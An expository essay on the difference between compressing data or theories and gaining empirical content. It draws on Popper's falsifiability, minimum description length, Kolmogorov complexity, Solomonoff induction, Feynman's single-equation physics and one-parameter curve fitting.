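# Compression and Empirical Content: When a More Compact Explanation Is Mistaken for New Knowledge

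## What separates a shorter account from new knowledge?

Compression means describing the same data or claims in fewer symbols. Several famous discoveries also replaced a long list of observations with a few laws, but a shorter description need not contain anything new about the world. The empirical content of a theory is the set of possible observations that would contradict it, and an author can shorten an account greatly without changing that content. Readers and authors then easily mistake the shorter account for a discovery.

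Some writers come close to equating a shorter account with new knowledge. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin holds that "comprehension is compression", and many researchers in information theory and AI agree. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers an example that makes this dictum hard to accept as it stands.

### Kepler and the stenographer

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades with unprecedented precision. Johannes Kepler reduced those records to three laws. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus (one of the two fixed points that define an ellipse). The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the time a planet takes to complete its orbit is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Suppose a stenographer abbreviates the recurring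 terms in the same records and fits them into a much thinner book.

Kepler and the stenographer have both compressed Brahe's records, but they differ in more than brevity. Kepler can calculate where Venus will be next month from a few earlier positions, and he can apply the same laws to a planet that Brahe never saw. The stenographer can do neither, because the shorthand depends on regularities in Brahe's notation, which have no bearing on how planets move. Queloz and Beckmann treat compression as a by-product of understanding, so on their view we need to establish which structure the author of a compression has captured.

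A stenographer who invents a good shorthand can expect it to work on other catalogues in the same notation. That expectation could turn out to be wrong, but it is only about the catalogues. Content is always about some subject, and an author can learn a lot about a notation or a body of literature without learning anything about the things it describes.

If Brahe had one night recorded Mars ten degrees away from where he saw it, the stenographer could have abbreviated the false entry as easily as the true one. Kepler would have had to give up either the entry or the ellipse.

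### What a theory rules out

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper generalized this idea. He used "basic statement" to mean a report of a single observable fact, such as the position of Mars at a given hour. He defined a theory's empirical content as the class of basic statements that contradict it, so a theory has more content when it rules out more possible observations.

Compare "all planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus" with "all planets move in some curve". The second sentence is the shorter. To see what each one forbids, take the plane in which a planet moves, and let *r* be the planet's distance from the Sun and *θ* its direction as seen from the Sun. The ellipse then requires that

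1/*r* = *A* + *B* cos *θ* + *C* sin *θ*,

where *A*, *B* and *C* are three numbers that stay fixed for that planet. Three positions in different directions are enough to calculate them. A fourth position must then satisfy the equation, and so must every later one. Any position that misses by more than the error of measurement contradicts the theory. No list of positions, however long, can do the same to "some curve", because some curve passes through any finite set of points.

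Popper distinguished two ways in which a claim can gain content. It can become more universal or more precise. "All heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses" is more universal than "all planets move in ellipses" because it rules out everything the claim about planets does, and also rules out some paths for moons and comets. "All planets move in circles" is more precise than "all planets move in ellipses". A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so any observation that contradicts the ellipse claim also contradicts the circle claim, but many observations contradict only the circle claim. A claim that rules out more is also less likely to be true before anyone has checked it.

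Popper ranked one theory above another in content only if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. He therefore left some pairs unranked. For example, the claim that planets move in circles is more precise than the claim that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, but less universal. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum found a worse difficulty in 1976. Worrall (2003) explains in *Adhocness and Content-Increase* that the ranking breaks down whenever two theories contradict each other, as successive theories in science usually do. Kepler's laws and Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation are an example. Under Kepler's laws, planets follow exact ellipses. Newton's theory forbids this, because planets pull on one another as well as on the Sun, and it predicts slightly disturbed ellipses that Kepler's laws forbid. Since neither theory forbids everything the other forbids, Newton's does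 not have more content by Popper's definition, although it covers falling stones, moons and comets as well as planets.

Worrall accepts the criticism and proposes a repair, which he works out for Galileo's law of falling bodies. Galileo took the acceleration of a falling body to be constant. In Newton's theory it is

*a* = *G* *m* / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant, *m* is the mass of the Earth and *r* is the distance to the Earth's centre, so the acceleration grows slightly as the body falls. From the top of the Tower of Pisa to the ground the change is about two parts in a hundred thousand, far too small for Galileo to have detected. Newton's theory therefore does not entail Galileo's law, but it does entail a substitute that no observer of the time could have told from it. The relation does not run the other way, since nobody can derive Newton's theory, or a near copy of it, from Galileo's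 law. This asymmetry is what justifies the judgement that Newton's theory has more content. It is also the standard example of unification, the bringing of facts that seemed independent under one theory.

The repair makes comparisons of content less absolute than Popper wanted, because one has to state which observations are being considered and how accurate they are. Two theories that agree on every measurement made so far may still predict different values at the next decimal place, and better instruments can then decide between them.

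### Three achievements that go by one name

People may call an explanation simpler because it recodes some records, restates a theory, or identifies a regularity that also covers cases nobody has observed. An invented planet illustrates the differences. An astronomer has measured its distance from the Sun at 0, 90 and 180 degrees around its orbit and found 80, 96 and 120 million kilometres. Nobody has yet measured the distance at 270 degrees.

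Recoding only shortens the record. For example, the astronomer might drop the units, or list the three numbers in a fixed order and leave out the angles.

To find a regularity, the astronomer has to go beyond the record. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus fits the three measurements if

*r* = 96 / (1 + 0.2 cos *θ*),

and the same formula gives a distance of 96 million kilometres at 270 degrees. It also gives a distance for every direction in between.

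A restatement is a new account with the same observable consequences as what people already accepted. Suppose everyone accepts the formula, and a second astronomer then describes the orbit using a fixed point 40 million kilometres from the Sun. The planet's distance from the Sun and its distance from that point always add up to 200 million kilometres. At 90 degrees, for instance, the distances are 96 and 104 million kilometres. Many people would find this description simpler than a formula with a cosine in it, but it describes the same ellipse.

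The table shows which distances, in millions of kilometres, the author of each account has to accept. It includes "some curve" for comparison.

| Account | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° (not yet observed) | Another planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand copy of the records | 80 | 96 | 120 | no commitment | no commitment |
| The records, and "it moves in some curve" | 80 | 96 | 120 | any distance | no commitment |
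| Ellipse, as a formula | 80 | 96 | 120 | 96 | no commitment |
| Ellipse, as two distances with a fixed sum | 80 | 96 | 120 | 96 | no commitment |
| The records, and "all planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus" | 80 | 96 | 120 | 96 | some ellipse, of any size |

If an observer now measures 110 million kilometres at 270 degrees, the author of the shorthand copy just adds an entry. Both versions of the ellipse predict 96 million kilometres there, so both are wrong. No measurement of the planet's position could favour one version over the other. The second astronomer may have made the orbit easier to picture or draw, but can't claim to have discovered anything more about where the planet goes.

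Whether an account is a restatement depends on what its audience already accepts. Someone who had only the three measurements and inferred the fixed sum from them would have discovered the regularity. When the second astronomer states the same sum, it adds nothing, because the formula was already known. Judging a compact new theory therefore requires knowing what people in the field could already derive without it.

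Philosophers once disputed whether Kepler's ellipse was new knowledge or only a shorter account of known observations. In *A System of Logic* (first published in 1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished inference from what he called "short-hand registration of facts known". Someone who has checked every known planet and says "all the planets shine by reflected light" is registering facts, while "all planets shine by reflected light" is an inference because it extends to planets nobody has found. Mill considered Kepler's ellipse a registration. He compared Kepler to a navigator who sails right round a coast and then calls the land an island, because Kepler had found a convenient expression for places already observed. Mill accepted that it was a real inference to conclude that Mars would keep to the same path, but astronomers had drawn it long before Kepler, since they knew that the planets return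 to the same places.

William Whewell, the philosopher and historian of science whom Mill was criticising, objected that the word "orbit" already implies a continuous line and a periodic motion, as *Whewell on Kepler on the Orbit of Mars* recounts. On this reading, Kepler was also making a claim about the unobserved positions when he called the orbit an ellipse.

Mill was right that the bare sentence "the observed places of Mars lie on an ellipse" involves no inference. But he underrated what Kepler had added to the power of prediction. An astronomer who knows only that the invented planet retraces its path can expect 80, 96 and 120 again on the next circuit, but can't predict the figure for 270 degrees. That requires the shape of the path, which Kepler contributed. Wording alone is also not enough to identify a claim, since an author can use the same sentence about an ellipse as a summary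 or as a claim. It is a claim if the author would withdraw it on learning of a position that lies off the curve.

### Empty theories and false theories

A theory is empty if no possible observation would contradict it, and false if the world is not as the theory describes it. These are separate failures. The claim that all planets move in circles is false, but it has more content than the claim that they move in ellipses. The claim that all planets move in some curve is true, as far as anyone knows, but nearly useless. A statement can also have both faults. "Somewhere in the universe there is a planet with a square orbit" is almost certainly false, yet observing a planet in a different orbit would not contradict it.

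Someone who holds an empty theory never meets a contrary observation and may come to regard that record as evidence, whereas someone who holds a false theory runs into errors and can learn from them. In the 1840s, astronomers who combined Newton's theory with the assumption of seven planets got the orbit of Uranus wrong. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier assumed an eighth planet and used the errors in the predicted path of Uranus to estimate the new planet's mass and orbit. Observers then found Neptune. Adams and Leverrier could do this only because the theory they were correcting made predictions definite enough to be wrong by a measurable amount.

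Some false claims are also closer to the truth than others, and the difference matters in practice. Worrall notes that Kepler's laws are strictly false if Newton's theory is right. Yet they let Kepler predict the planets' positions to within a small fraction of a degree. Mill considered "all planets shine by reflected light" false because double stars revolve round a centre and give off their own light, but he still classed it as a genuine, if bad, inference.

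More content is not always better. A theory that contradicts itself forbids every observation, including the ones people actually make, because any conclusion can be derived from it. Popper placed such theories at one end of his scale and empty ones at the other, with all of empirical science in between. Scientists want a theory that forbids a great deal but has so far not forbidden anything that happened.

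Some empty accounts are still useful as frameworks. A framework is a vocabulary or set of principles for building theories, and it may predict nothing until someone adds assumptions. For example, "planets move in some curve" is a very simple framework that an astronomer turns into a theory by specifying the curve. The predictions come from the specified curve, so if they fail, the astronomer can keep the framework and try another curve. For the same reason, successful predictions don't support the framework.

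## What does it show that data can be described briefly?

Kepler and the stenographer both shortened Brahe's records. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced a way to measure and compare such reductions, the minimum description length principle (MDL). Under MDL, we choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the bits needed to state the hypothesis. A short description can be strong evidence of a regularity, but only if the analyst follows certain rules about when to choose the code and what to count.

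### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible data set its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. MDL uses only prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the symbols *a*, *b* and *c* form a prefix code. If *c* had the codeword 01 instead, a reader who saw a 0 couldn't tell whether it was an *a* or the start of a *c*.

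Short codewords are scarce. There are only two binary strings of length one and four of length two, and in a prefix code, using a string as a codeword rules out every longer string that begins with it. High probabilities are scarce too, because probabilities must add up to one. At most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more. The Kraft inequality makes the match exact. For every probability distribution *P*, there is a prefix code that gives each outcome *x* a codeword of −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits, apart from rounding, so an outcome with probability 1/8 gets three bits. Every prefix code corresponds to a distribution in the same way.

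A hypothesis *H* that gives probabilities to data therefore comes with a code of its own, and the length of the data *D* in that code is

*L*(*D*|*H*) = −log *P*(*D*|*H*).

If the data follow *H*, no other code is shorter on average than the one based on *H*. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) shows how to build such a code from an ordinary formula. One adds an assumption about how large measurement errors tend to be, and the code length of the data is then the number of bits needed to record how far each point lies from the formula's prediction.

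Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one that minimises *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), the length of a two-part code. *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is given. A polynomial with enough terms passes exactly through any set of points and leaves no errors to record, but its many coefficients make *L*(*H*) large. A straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors, which make *L*(*D*|*H*) large. The sum is usually smallest for a polynomial between these extremes.

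### A thousand outcomes in 727 bits

Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 outcomes, each a 1 or a 0, and 800 are ones. Copying the record takes 1,000 bits. The experimenter can instead state the number of ones and then specify which arrangement with that many ones occurred. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) uses a code of this form to specify which of many variables matter in a statistical model.

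The number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it costs log 1001, or about 10 bits. Write C(1000, 800) for the number of ways to arrange 800 ones among 1,000 places. Picking out one arrangement costs the logarithm of that number, about 717 bits, so the total is

log 1001 + log C(1000, 800) ≈ 10 + 717 = 727 bits.

In the two-part code, *H* is the hypothesis that the data contain 800 ones and that all arrangements of them are equally likely. *L*(*H*) is 10 bits and *L*(*D*|*H*) is 717 bits.

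The same scheme makes some records longer. If 500 of the outcomes are ones, specifying their arrangement takes about 995 bits and the total is 1,005, which is more than copying the record would take. A code that is short for some data has to be long for other data, much as a theory with empirical content has to rule something out.

The scheme also misses many patterns. A record of 800 ones followed by 200 zeros takes 727 bits too, although someone who noticed the pattern could say where the ones stop in about 10 bits. Rissanen called whatever a given model leaves uncompressed "noise", and accepted that there might always be another model that could compress it.

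### When a short code is evidence

The experimenter has saved 273 bits, which would be very unlikely to happen by luck if a fair coin had produced the record. All 2^1000 sequences would then be equally probable, and only a tiny fraction of them can have codewords as short as 727 bits, because there are far fewer codewords that short than there are sequences.

Bloem and de Rooij (2018), in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*, state the general result, which goes by the name of the no-hypercompression inequality. Suppose the data come from a distribution *P*, whose own code has length −log *P*(*D*), and let *L* be any other code that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. Then

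Probability that [−log *P*(*D*)] − *L*(*D*) ≥ *K* is at most 2^(−*K*).

The proof uses the distribution *Q* that corresponds to the code *L*. The number of bits saved is log(*Q*(*D*)/*P*(*D*)). When the data come from *P*, the average value of *Q*(*D*)/*P*(*D*) is at most one, because multiplying each ratio by *P*(*D*) and adding the results gives the sum of the *Q*(*D*), which is at most one. Since the ratio is never negative, the probability that it reaches 2^*K*, which corresponds to saving *K* bits, is at most 2^(−*K*). *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) notes that this last step is Markov's inequality.

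If *P* is true, a saving of 10 bits therefore has a probability below one in a thousand, and a saving of 20 bits below one in a million. For the 273 bits in the example, the bound is less than one in 10^82, so the experimenter can safely reject the fair coin. *Safe Testing* (2019) recounts a 2005 result by Ryabko and Monarev, who applied the method to the output of standard random number generators, using ordinary compression programs such as zip. The files shrank substantially, which showed that the numbers were not so random.

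The inequality justifies rejecting *P*, but it doesn't confirm the pattern the analyst had in mind. Bloem and de Rooij illustrate this with networks that contain a clique, a set of points that are all directly linked to one another. An analyst can describe such a network by naming the clique and then listing only the remaining links. If this description is shorter than the one given by the code for a random network by enough bits, the analyst can reject that random model. But the new code may be shorter only because it stores the remaining links more efficiently, in which case it would have been shorter even without the clique. Bloem and de Rooij therefore advise using the random network's code for the remaining links.

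The stenographer's shorthand could pass the same test. If it were fixed in advance and tried on a new volume of Brahe's records, it would save far more than 20 bits compared with a code that assumes the characters were written at random. That saving would be evidence that the writing isn't random, but it wouldn't be evidence about planets, because the rejected hypothesis concerns only the characters on the page.

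### Codes chosen after the fact

The analyst must fix the code before seeing the data. Grünwald points out that after seeing the data, anyone can design a code that assigns the codeword "1" to the observed sequence and no codeword to any other. This saves 999 of the 1,000 bits, but the saving is not evidence of anything, because the designer could have done the same with any sequence.

A reader who receives the message "1" can't recover the data without the codebook, which has to contain all 1,000 outcomes. If the designer counts the codebook's length as part of the description, the saving disappears.

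An analyst can legitimately search for a good code if the description length includes the bits needed to identify the code chosen. Suppose an analyst prepares 1,024 codes, tries them all on the data and keeps the best. Identifying that code takes 10 bits. With those bits included, the whole procedure is a single code fixed in advance, and the inequality applies to whatever saving remains. Bloem and de Rooij likewise let a researcher try any number of cliques on one network, because the description must specify the clique it uses.

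The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, counts a model's own size as part of the compressed file. CoRecursive's *The Hutter Prize* explains that a large language model can therefore beat every record in the contest without winning a prize.

People who state theories in words rarely keep such accounts. The total should include the definitions that readers must learn first and the choice of this formulation over those that were tried and dropped. A one-sentence theory may be short only because it relies on a very large codebook.

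### Paying for flexibility

In the two-part code, *L*(*H*) depends on how the analyst chooses to encode hypotheses, and there are many reasonable ways to do it. Later work by Rissanen and others, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, avoids much of this difficulty by assigning one code to a whole model, a family of hypotheses of the same form, such as all the possible biases of a coin.

The construction begins with every data set *x* that could have occurred. For each one, the analyst finds the highest probability that any hypothesis in the model gives it. These maxima usually add up to more than one, since different hypotheses supply them, so the analyst divides each by the sum to get a proper distribution. Write *Ĥ* for the hypothesis that fits the actual data best. The code length is then

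−log *P*(*D*|*Ĥ*) + log Σ max *P*(*x*|*H*),

where the sum runs over every possible *x* and the maximum over every *H* in the model. The first term measures how badly the model fits. The second, the parametric complexity, is the same whatever the data turn out to be. It measures the model's flexibility, or how many different data sets it could have fitted.

A model that contains a single hypothesis has a sum of one and a parametric complexity of zero. At the other extreme, if a model contains a perfect fit for each of the 2^1000 possible records, the sum is 2^1000 and the complexity is 1,000 bits. Encoding the record with its best-fitting hypothesis then takes zero bits, but the complexity term cancels that saving, so the total is no shorter than a copy of the record. "The planet moves in some curve" is a model of this second kind.

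The biased-coin model is close to the first extreme. For 1,000 outcomes the sum is about 40, so the complexity is a little over 5 bits. The best-fitting bias, 0.8, encodes the record in 722 bits, so the total is again about 727. Grünwald interprets the complexity as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses that can be distinguished using the data. A thousand tosses are therefore enough to distinguish only about 40 biases, however precisely each one is specified.

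For many standard models the complexity grows by about half of log *n* for each adjustable parameter, where *n* is the number of observations. But models with equally many parameters can still differ in flexibility, and some formulas with a single adjustable number can fit almost anything. Grünwald's example comes from the psychology of perception. Stevens' model and Fechner's model both relate a physical quantity *x*, such as the intensity of a light, to a felt quantity *y*, such as its brightness:

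Stevens: *y* = *a* *x*^*b* + noise

Fechner: *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*) + noise.

Fechner's and Stevens' models each have two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model, with *a* and *b* fixed, and then fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted better in 67% of the trials, so choosing by fit alone would usually have picked the wrong model. Stevens' model has a much larger parametric complexity, so MDL prefers Fechner's when the two fit equally well. Four points is a very small sample, and a larger one would make it harder for the wrong formula to fit the noise. But the result shows that when two formulas are equally short, a better fit is not necessarily evidence for the formula that achieves it.

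Refined MDL still leaves some choices to the analyst. For some very common models, including the bell curve with an unknown centre, the sum in the complexity term is infinite. To deal with this, Grünwald and Roos add what they call a luckiness function, which favours some hypotheses in the model over others. The analyst gets good results from small samples if the data are of the favoured kind, but needs more data otherwise. Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that the choice of function is often partly subjective.

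### Description as forecasting

Code length also has a meaning that does not involve messages or codebooks. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first outcome, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ −log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Each term on the right is the penalty for a forecaster who assigns a probability to the next outcome after seeing the earlier ones. The penalty is 0.15 bits if the forecaster gave 90% to the outcome that occurred, and 3.3 bits if the forecaster gave it 10%. The code length equals the total penalty, so every code corresponds to a way of forecasting, and vice versa.

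Suppose a forecaster of the same 1,000 outcomes doesn't know in advance that 800 will be ones. After *m* outcomes, of which *m*₁ were ones, the forecaster assigns a probability of (*m*₁ + ½)/(*m* + 1) to the next outcome being a one. The first forecast is 50%, and if eight of the first ten outcomes are ones, the next forecast is 77%. After all 1,000 outcomes, the total penalty is about 727 bits, regardless of their order. On this reading, MDL selects the model that would have forecast the data best if its user had relied at every step only on the outcomes so far.

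This is the best reason to think that a short description can be more than a convenient way to record the data. But the forecasts all concern outcomes inside the sample. Forecasting outcome 1,001 requires assuming that it will come from the same source as the rest. If someone swaps the coin after the thousandth toss, 727 bits is still a correct figure for the old record, but the next forecasts will be wrong. Rissanen wanted to avoid assumptions about what had generated the data, which is possible when describing a sample but not when using it to forecast new cases.

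### A strategy or a claim about the world

MDL is a precise version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. Two computer scientists, Geoffrey Webb and Pedro Domingos, criticised the razor in the 1990s. Grünwald, who replies to both, sorts the criticisms into two charges. The first is that the razor is arbitrary, because changing the code used to describe hypotheses can make a complex one short and a simple one long. The second, which Webb raised, is that the razor is false, because the processes scientists study are often very complicated.

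Grünwald answers the first objection with refined MDL, which prescribes a particular code. This works well for comparing a few well-behaved models, but less well when the analyst has to choose a luckiness function.

In reply to the second charge, Grünwald says that MDL is a strategy for small samples, and that a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Using it does not require believing that simple models are more likely to be true. Suppose the real relation between two quantities is an exponential curve plus noise, and an analyst uses MDL to fit polynomials to it, none of which is correct. With only a few points, the analyst will select a polynomial with few terms. As more points arrive, the selected polynomial will gain terms and come closer to the true curve. If the analyst starts with a simple family of polynomials, its best member will probably predict new points about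 as well as it fitted the old ones. If the analyst allows every polynomial, the best fit may be nearly perfect on the old points but wildly wrong on new ones.

Grünwald's defence is convincing, but it limits what anyone may conclude from a short description. If an analyst uses MDL on twenty points and gets a quadratic, that is a reason to forecast with a quadratic, but not to believe that the underlying process is quadratic. With two thousand points, the same analyst might get a polynomial of degree five. Grünwald and Roos also report that unmodified MDL can do worse than it should when all the models under comparison are wrong but some are still useful, a situation Grünwald regards as common.

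### The choice of language

One way to try to avoid choosing a model is to allow every possible description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. A string that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits has a very short program. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every data set, so the measure is mainly of theoretical use.

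Program length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proved independently in the 1960s, puts a limit on how much. For any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B* there is a constant *c* such that, for every data set *D*,

|*K*_A(*D*) − *K*_B(*D*)| ≤ *c*,

where *K*_A and *K*_B are the complexities in the two languages. The reason is that a programmer can write a translator for *B* in language *A* and put it in front of any program for *B*. The translator has the same length whatever the data.

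The theorem does not specify how large *c* is. If the data run to billions of bits, a translator of 5,000 bits hardly matters. But if one theory is 200 bits shorter than another, a translator of that size means the other theory could be shorter in a different language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that for a given sequence, the difference in description length between two languages can be any size, depending on which two one picks. Anyone can define a language in which one short command prints the sequence, which repeats the codebook trick by building the codebook into the language.

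The two accounts of the invented planet's orbit, the cosine formula and the fixed sum of distances, are restatements of each other. Given the same assumption about measurement errors, they assign the same probability as each other to any set of positions, so *L*(*D*|*H*) is identical for both. Their total lengths can differ only in *L*(*H*), and which is shorter depends on whether the language can express cosines or distances between points more briefly. Refined MDL does not distinguish the two accounts, because its formula contains only the probabilities.

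### Does Solomonoff induction justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff used program length to define a method of prediction. If a general-purpose computer is fed an endless stream of random bits as its program, the chance that its output begins with a sequence *x* is roughly the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that print *x* first. A program that is ten bits shorter than another contributes 1,024 times as much. The method forecasts the next bit by comparing the probabilities of the two possible continuations, which favours the one that is easier to compress. If a computable process generated the data, the forecasts provably approach the correct probabilities with probability one.

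Many people have taken this as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argues that simplicity does no work in the proof. One can rewrite Solomonoff's predictor as a weighted average of hypotheses,

*ξ*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *μ*ᵢ(*x*),

where *μ*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to *x*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The average is at least as large as any one of its terms. The predictor's total penalty on any sequence can therefore exceed that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log *w*ᵢ bits. If hypothesis *i* is the correct one, this is a fixed cost that matters less and less as the data accumulate. The argument requires every weight to be greater than zero, a condition that secures the property Sterkenburg calls universal dominance. It does not require simpler hypotheses to have larger weights. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the same class of predictors results if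 the random input bits are not equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then a shorter program need not be a more probable one.

The weights can add up to no more than one, so with infinitely many hypotheses, all but a finite number must have tiny weights, and most long programs will be among them. This gives defenders of the razor a preference for simplicity, but a very weak one. The largest weight could still go to a program a million bits long, so the limit on the sum can't settle a choice between any two particular theories.

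An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that the guarantee also fails for every method that someone could actually run. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly calculating the predictor's forecast for the next bit and adding a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor keeps the guarantee only because no computer can calculate it, and any computable approximation to it loses the guarantee.

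Sterkenburg concludes that every usable method needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that suit some data and not others. Every predictor corresponds to some code, so it favours whatever is short in that code. Saying that a method prefers simple hypotheses is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the code, and Sterkenburg applies this to recent attempts to explain the success of neural networks by a preference for simplicity. It is more useful to ask which data a given bias suits. For example, the scheme that compressed the record with 800 ones to 727 bits works well for lopsided counts, but it needs 1,005 bits for a record that alternates between 0 and 1.

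## How can a short theory rule out almost nothing?

A theorist can make a theory look shorter by hiding some of its length in a definition or in the digits of a number, much as a programmer can hide a program's length in the programming language. A new definition doesn't change the theory's empirical content, but a number with enough digits can remove it entirely, because the theorist can choose the digits to match whatever happened.

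### All the laws of physics in one equation

In the second volume of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* (1964), the physicist Richard Feynman writes every law of physics as a single equation, *U* = 0. He calls *U* the "unworldliness" of a situation and builds it from laws that physicists already had. Newton's second law is **F** = *m***a**, so **F** − *m***a** should be zero, and Feynman calls this difference the mismatch of mechanics. Gauss's law relates the spreading of an electric field, ∇·**E**, to the density of charge *ρ* and a constant *ε*₀, and its mismatch is ∇·**E** − *ρ*/*ε*₀. Feynman squares each mismatch and adds a similar term for every other law:

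*U* = (**F** − *m***a**)² + (∇·**E** − *ρ*/*ε*₀)² + …

A square is never negative, so the sum *U* can be zero only if every term is zero. Setting the first term to zero gives **F** = *m***a**, setting the second to zero gives ∇·**E** = *ρ*/*ε*₀, and the remaining terms give the rest of the equations Feynman started from.

*U* = 0 rules out nothing until *U* is defined. The definition makes the equation a restatement of the old list, so it rules out exactly what the list does, which is a great deal. If force had turned out to be proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, Feynman would have changed the first term of the sum, and the equation would still be *U* = 0. Its brevity can't be evidence for the laws of physics, because any other laws would have produced an equation of the same length.

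Feynman did not think all compact notation was a trick like this. Physicists can also write the equations of electromagnetism very briefly in a notation that treats space and time together, but this notation suits only laws that keep the same form for all observers in steady relative motion. Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force acts instantly at any distance, lacks this property, so it cannot be written this way as it stands. Physicists therefore discovered something real about electromagnetism when they found that its equations fit the notation, whereas every conceivable law fits into *U*.

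### One number for any data

Scientists often judge how simple a formula is by counting its parameters, the numbers they can adjust to fit the data. In 1953 Enrico Fermi dismissed a calculation of Freeman Dyson's by quoting John von Neumann: "With four parameters I can fit an elephant." Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, drew an elephant's face with four adjustable numbers, not counting those they had set to zero. They had to exclude some trivial solutions, such as defining an "elephant curve" and drawing it with no parameters at all, much as Feynman did with *U*.

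Jin and Yuan also set aside a paper by Steven Piantadosi, *One parameter is always enough* (2018), whose formula draws any shape using a single number with hundreds or thousands of decimal places. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains how to construct such a number. The invented planet's three measured distances, 80, 96 and 120 million kilometres, are enough to show the method. In units of 8 million kilometres they are 10, 12 and 15, which in binary are 1010, 1100 and 1111. Writing these digits one after another behind the point gives

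*α* = 0.101011001111 in binary = 0.675537109375 in decimal.

To recover the data, multiply by 16, read off the whole number, and repeat with the remaining fraction:

16 × 0.675537109375 = **10**.80859375, which gives 80 million kilometres

16 × 0.80859375 = **12**.9375, which gives 96 million kilometres

16 × 0.9375 = **15**, which gives 120 million kilometres.

Multiplying by 16 shifts the binary digits four places to the left, so each step brings the next measurement to the front. Boué then replaces the repeated multiplication with a smooth function that does the same job:

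*f*(*x*) = sin²(2^(*xτ*) arcsin √*α*),

where *x* is the position of a value in the list and *τ* is the number of bits stored for each value. The formula has one adjustable number and doesn't look like a storage device. With suitable choices of *α*, Boué uses it to produce outlines of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

The formula compresses nothing, because *α* is as long as the data it encodes. Three measurements of four bits each take 12 bits, and *α* has 12 binary digits. In Boué's example, 50 random numbers of 8 bits each take 400 bits, so *α* has about 120 decimal digits. In a two-part code, *L*(*H*) would contain the entire record. For the three measurements, the formula's parametric complexity is also 12 bits.

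The formula also gives no usable prediction for the fourth position. After the third step the remaining fraction is zero, so the predicted distance at 270 degrees is zero, which would put the planet at the centre of the Sun. An analyst can change this prediction by adding four more digits to *α*. Adding 1100 gives 96 million kilometres, and adding 1110 gives 112 million. The ellipse that fits the three measurements allows only the first of these distances. By parameter count, the formula is simpler, with one parameter to the ellipse's three, but the ellipse rules out distances that the formula can be adjusted to fit.

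The formula is far more sensitive to rounding than the ellipse. Changing the last binary digit of *α* alters its value by less than 0.04% but moves the formula's value for the third measurement by 8 million kilometres. Enlarging the ellipse by the same percentage moves every point on it by less than 50,000 kilometres. If a formula fits the data only when a parameter is far more precise than the measurements, the parameter's digits may encode the data.

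### A patchwork law in a unified notation

Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher of science, proposes a general answer to the problem of wording. In *Has Science Established that the Cosmos is Physically Comprehensible?* (2012), he argues that people have failed to define unity because they looked at how theories are written instead of what they assert about the world. A theory is unified if it asserts the same laws for all the phenomena it applies to. If it asserts *N* different laws for *N* different ranges of phenomena, its degree of disunity is *N*.

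Maxwell tries this out on a patchwork version of Newton's law of gravitation. Up to some date *t*₀ the force between two bodies is *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*d*², as Newton held, and afterwards it is *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*d*³. Now suppose someone introduces a new convention, under which the symbol "*d*^*N*" means *d*^*N* until *t*₀ and *d*^(*N*+1) from then on. The two theories appear to change places:

Patchwork theory: *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/"*d*²" at all times

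Newton's theory: *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/"*d*²" until *t*₀, and *G* *m*₁*m*₂/"*d*" afterwards.

But the convention doesn't change the forces. If two bodies move twice as far apart, the force between them falls to a quarter on any date under Newton's theory, while under the patchwork theory it falls to a quarter before *t*₀ and to an eighth afterwards. The patchwork theory therefore still has a disunity of two, and Newton's a disunity of one. The same reasoning applies to *U* = 0, which contains as many different laws as the list it replaced.

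Maxwell distinguishes eight kinds of disunity and regards some as worse than others. A theory whose laws change with time or place has one of the most serious kinds. A theory with one force and three kinds of particle, of masses *m*, 2*m* and 3*m*, is also disunified, but much less seriously, because its laws hold everywhere.

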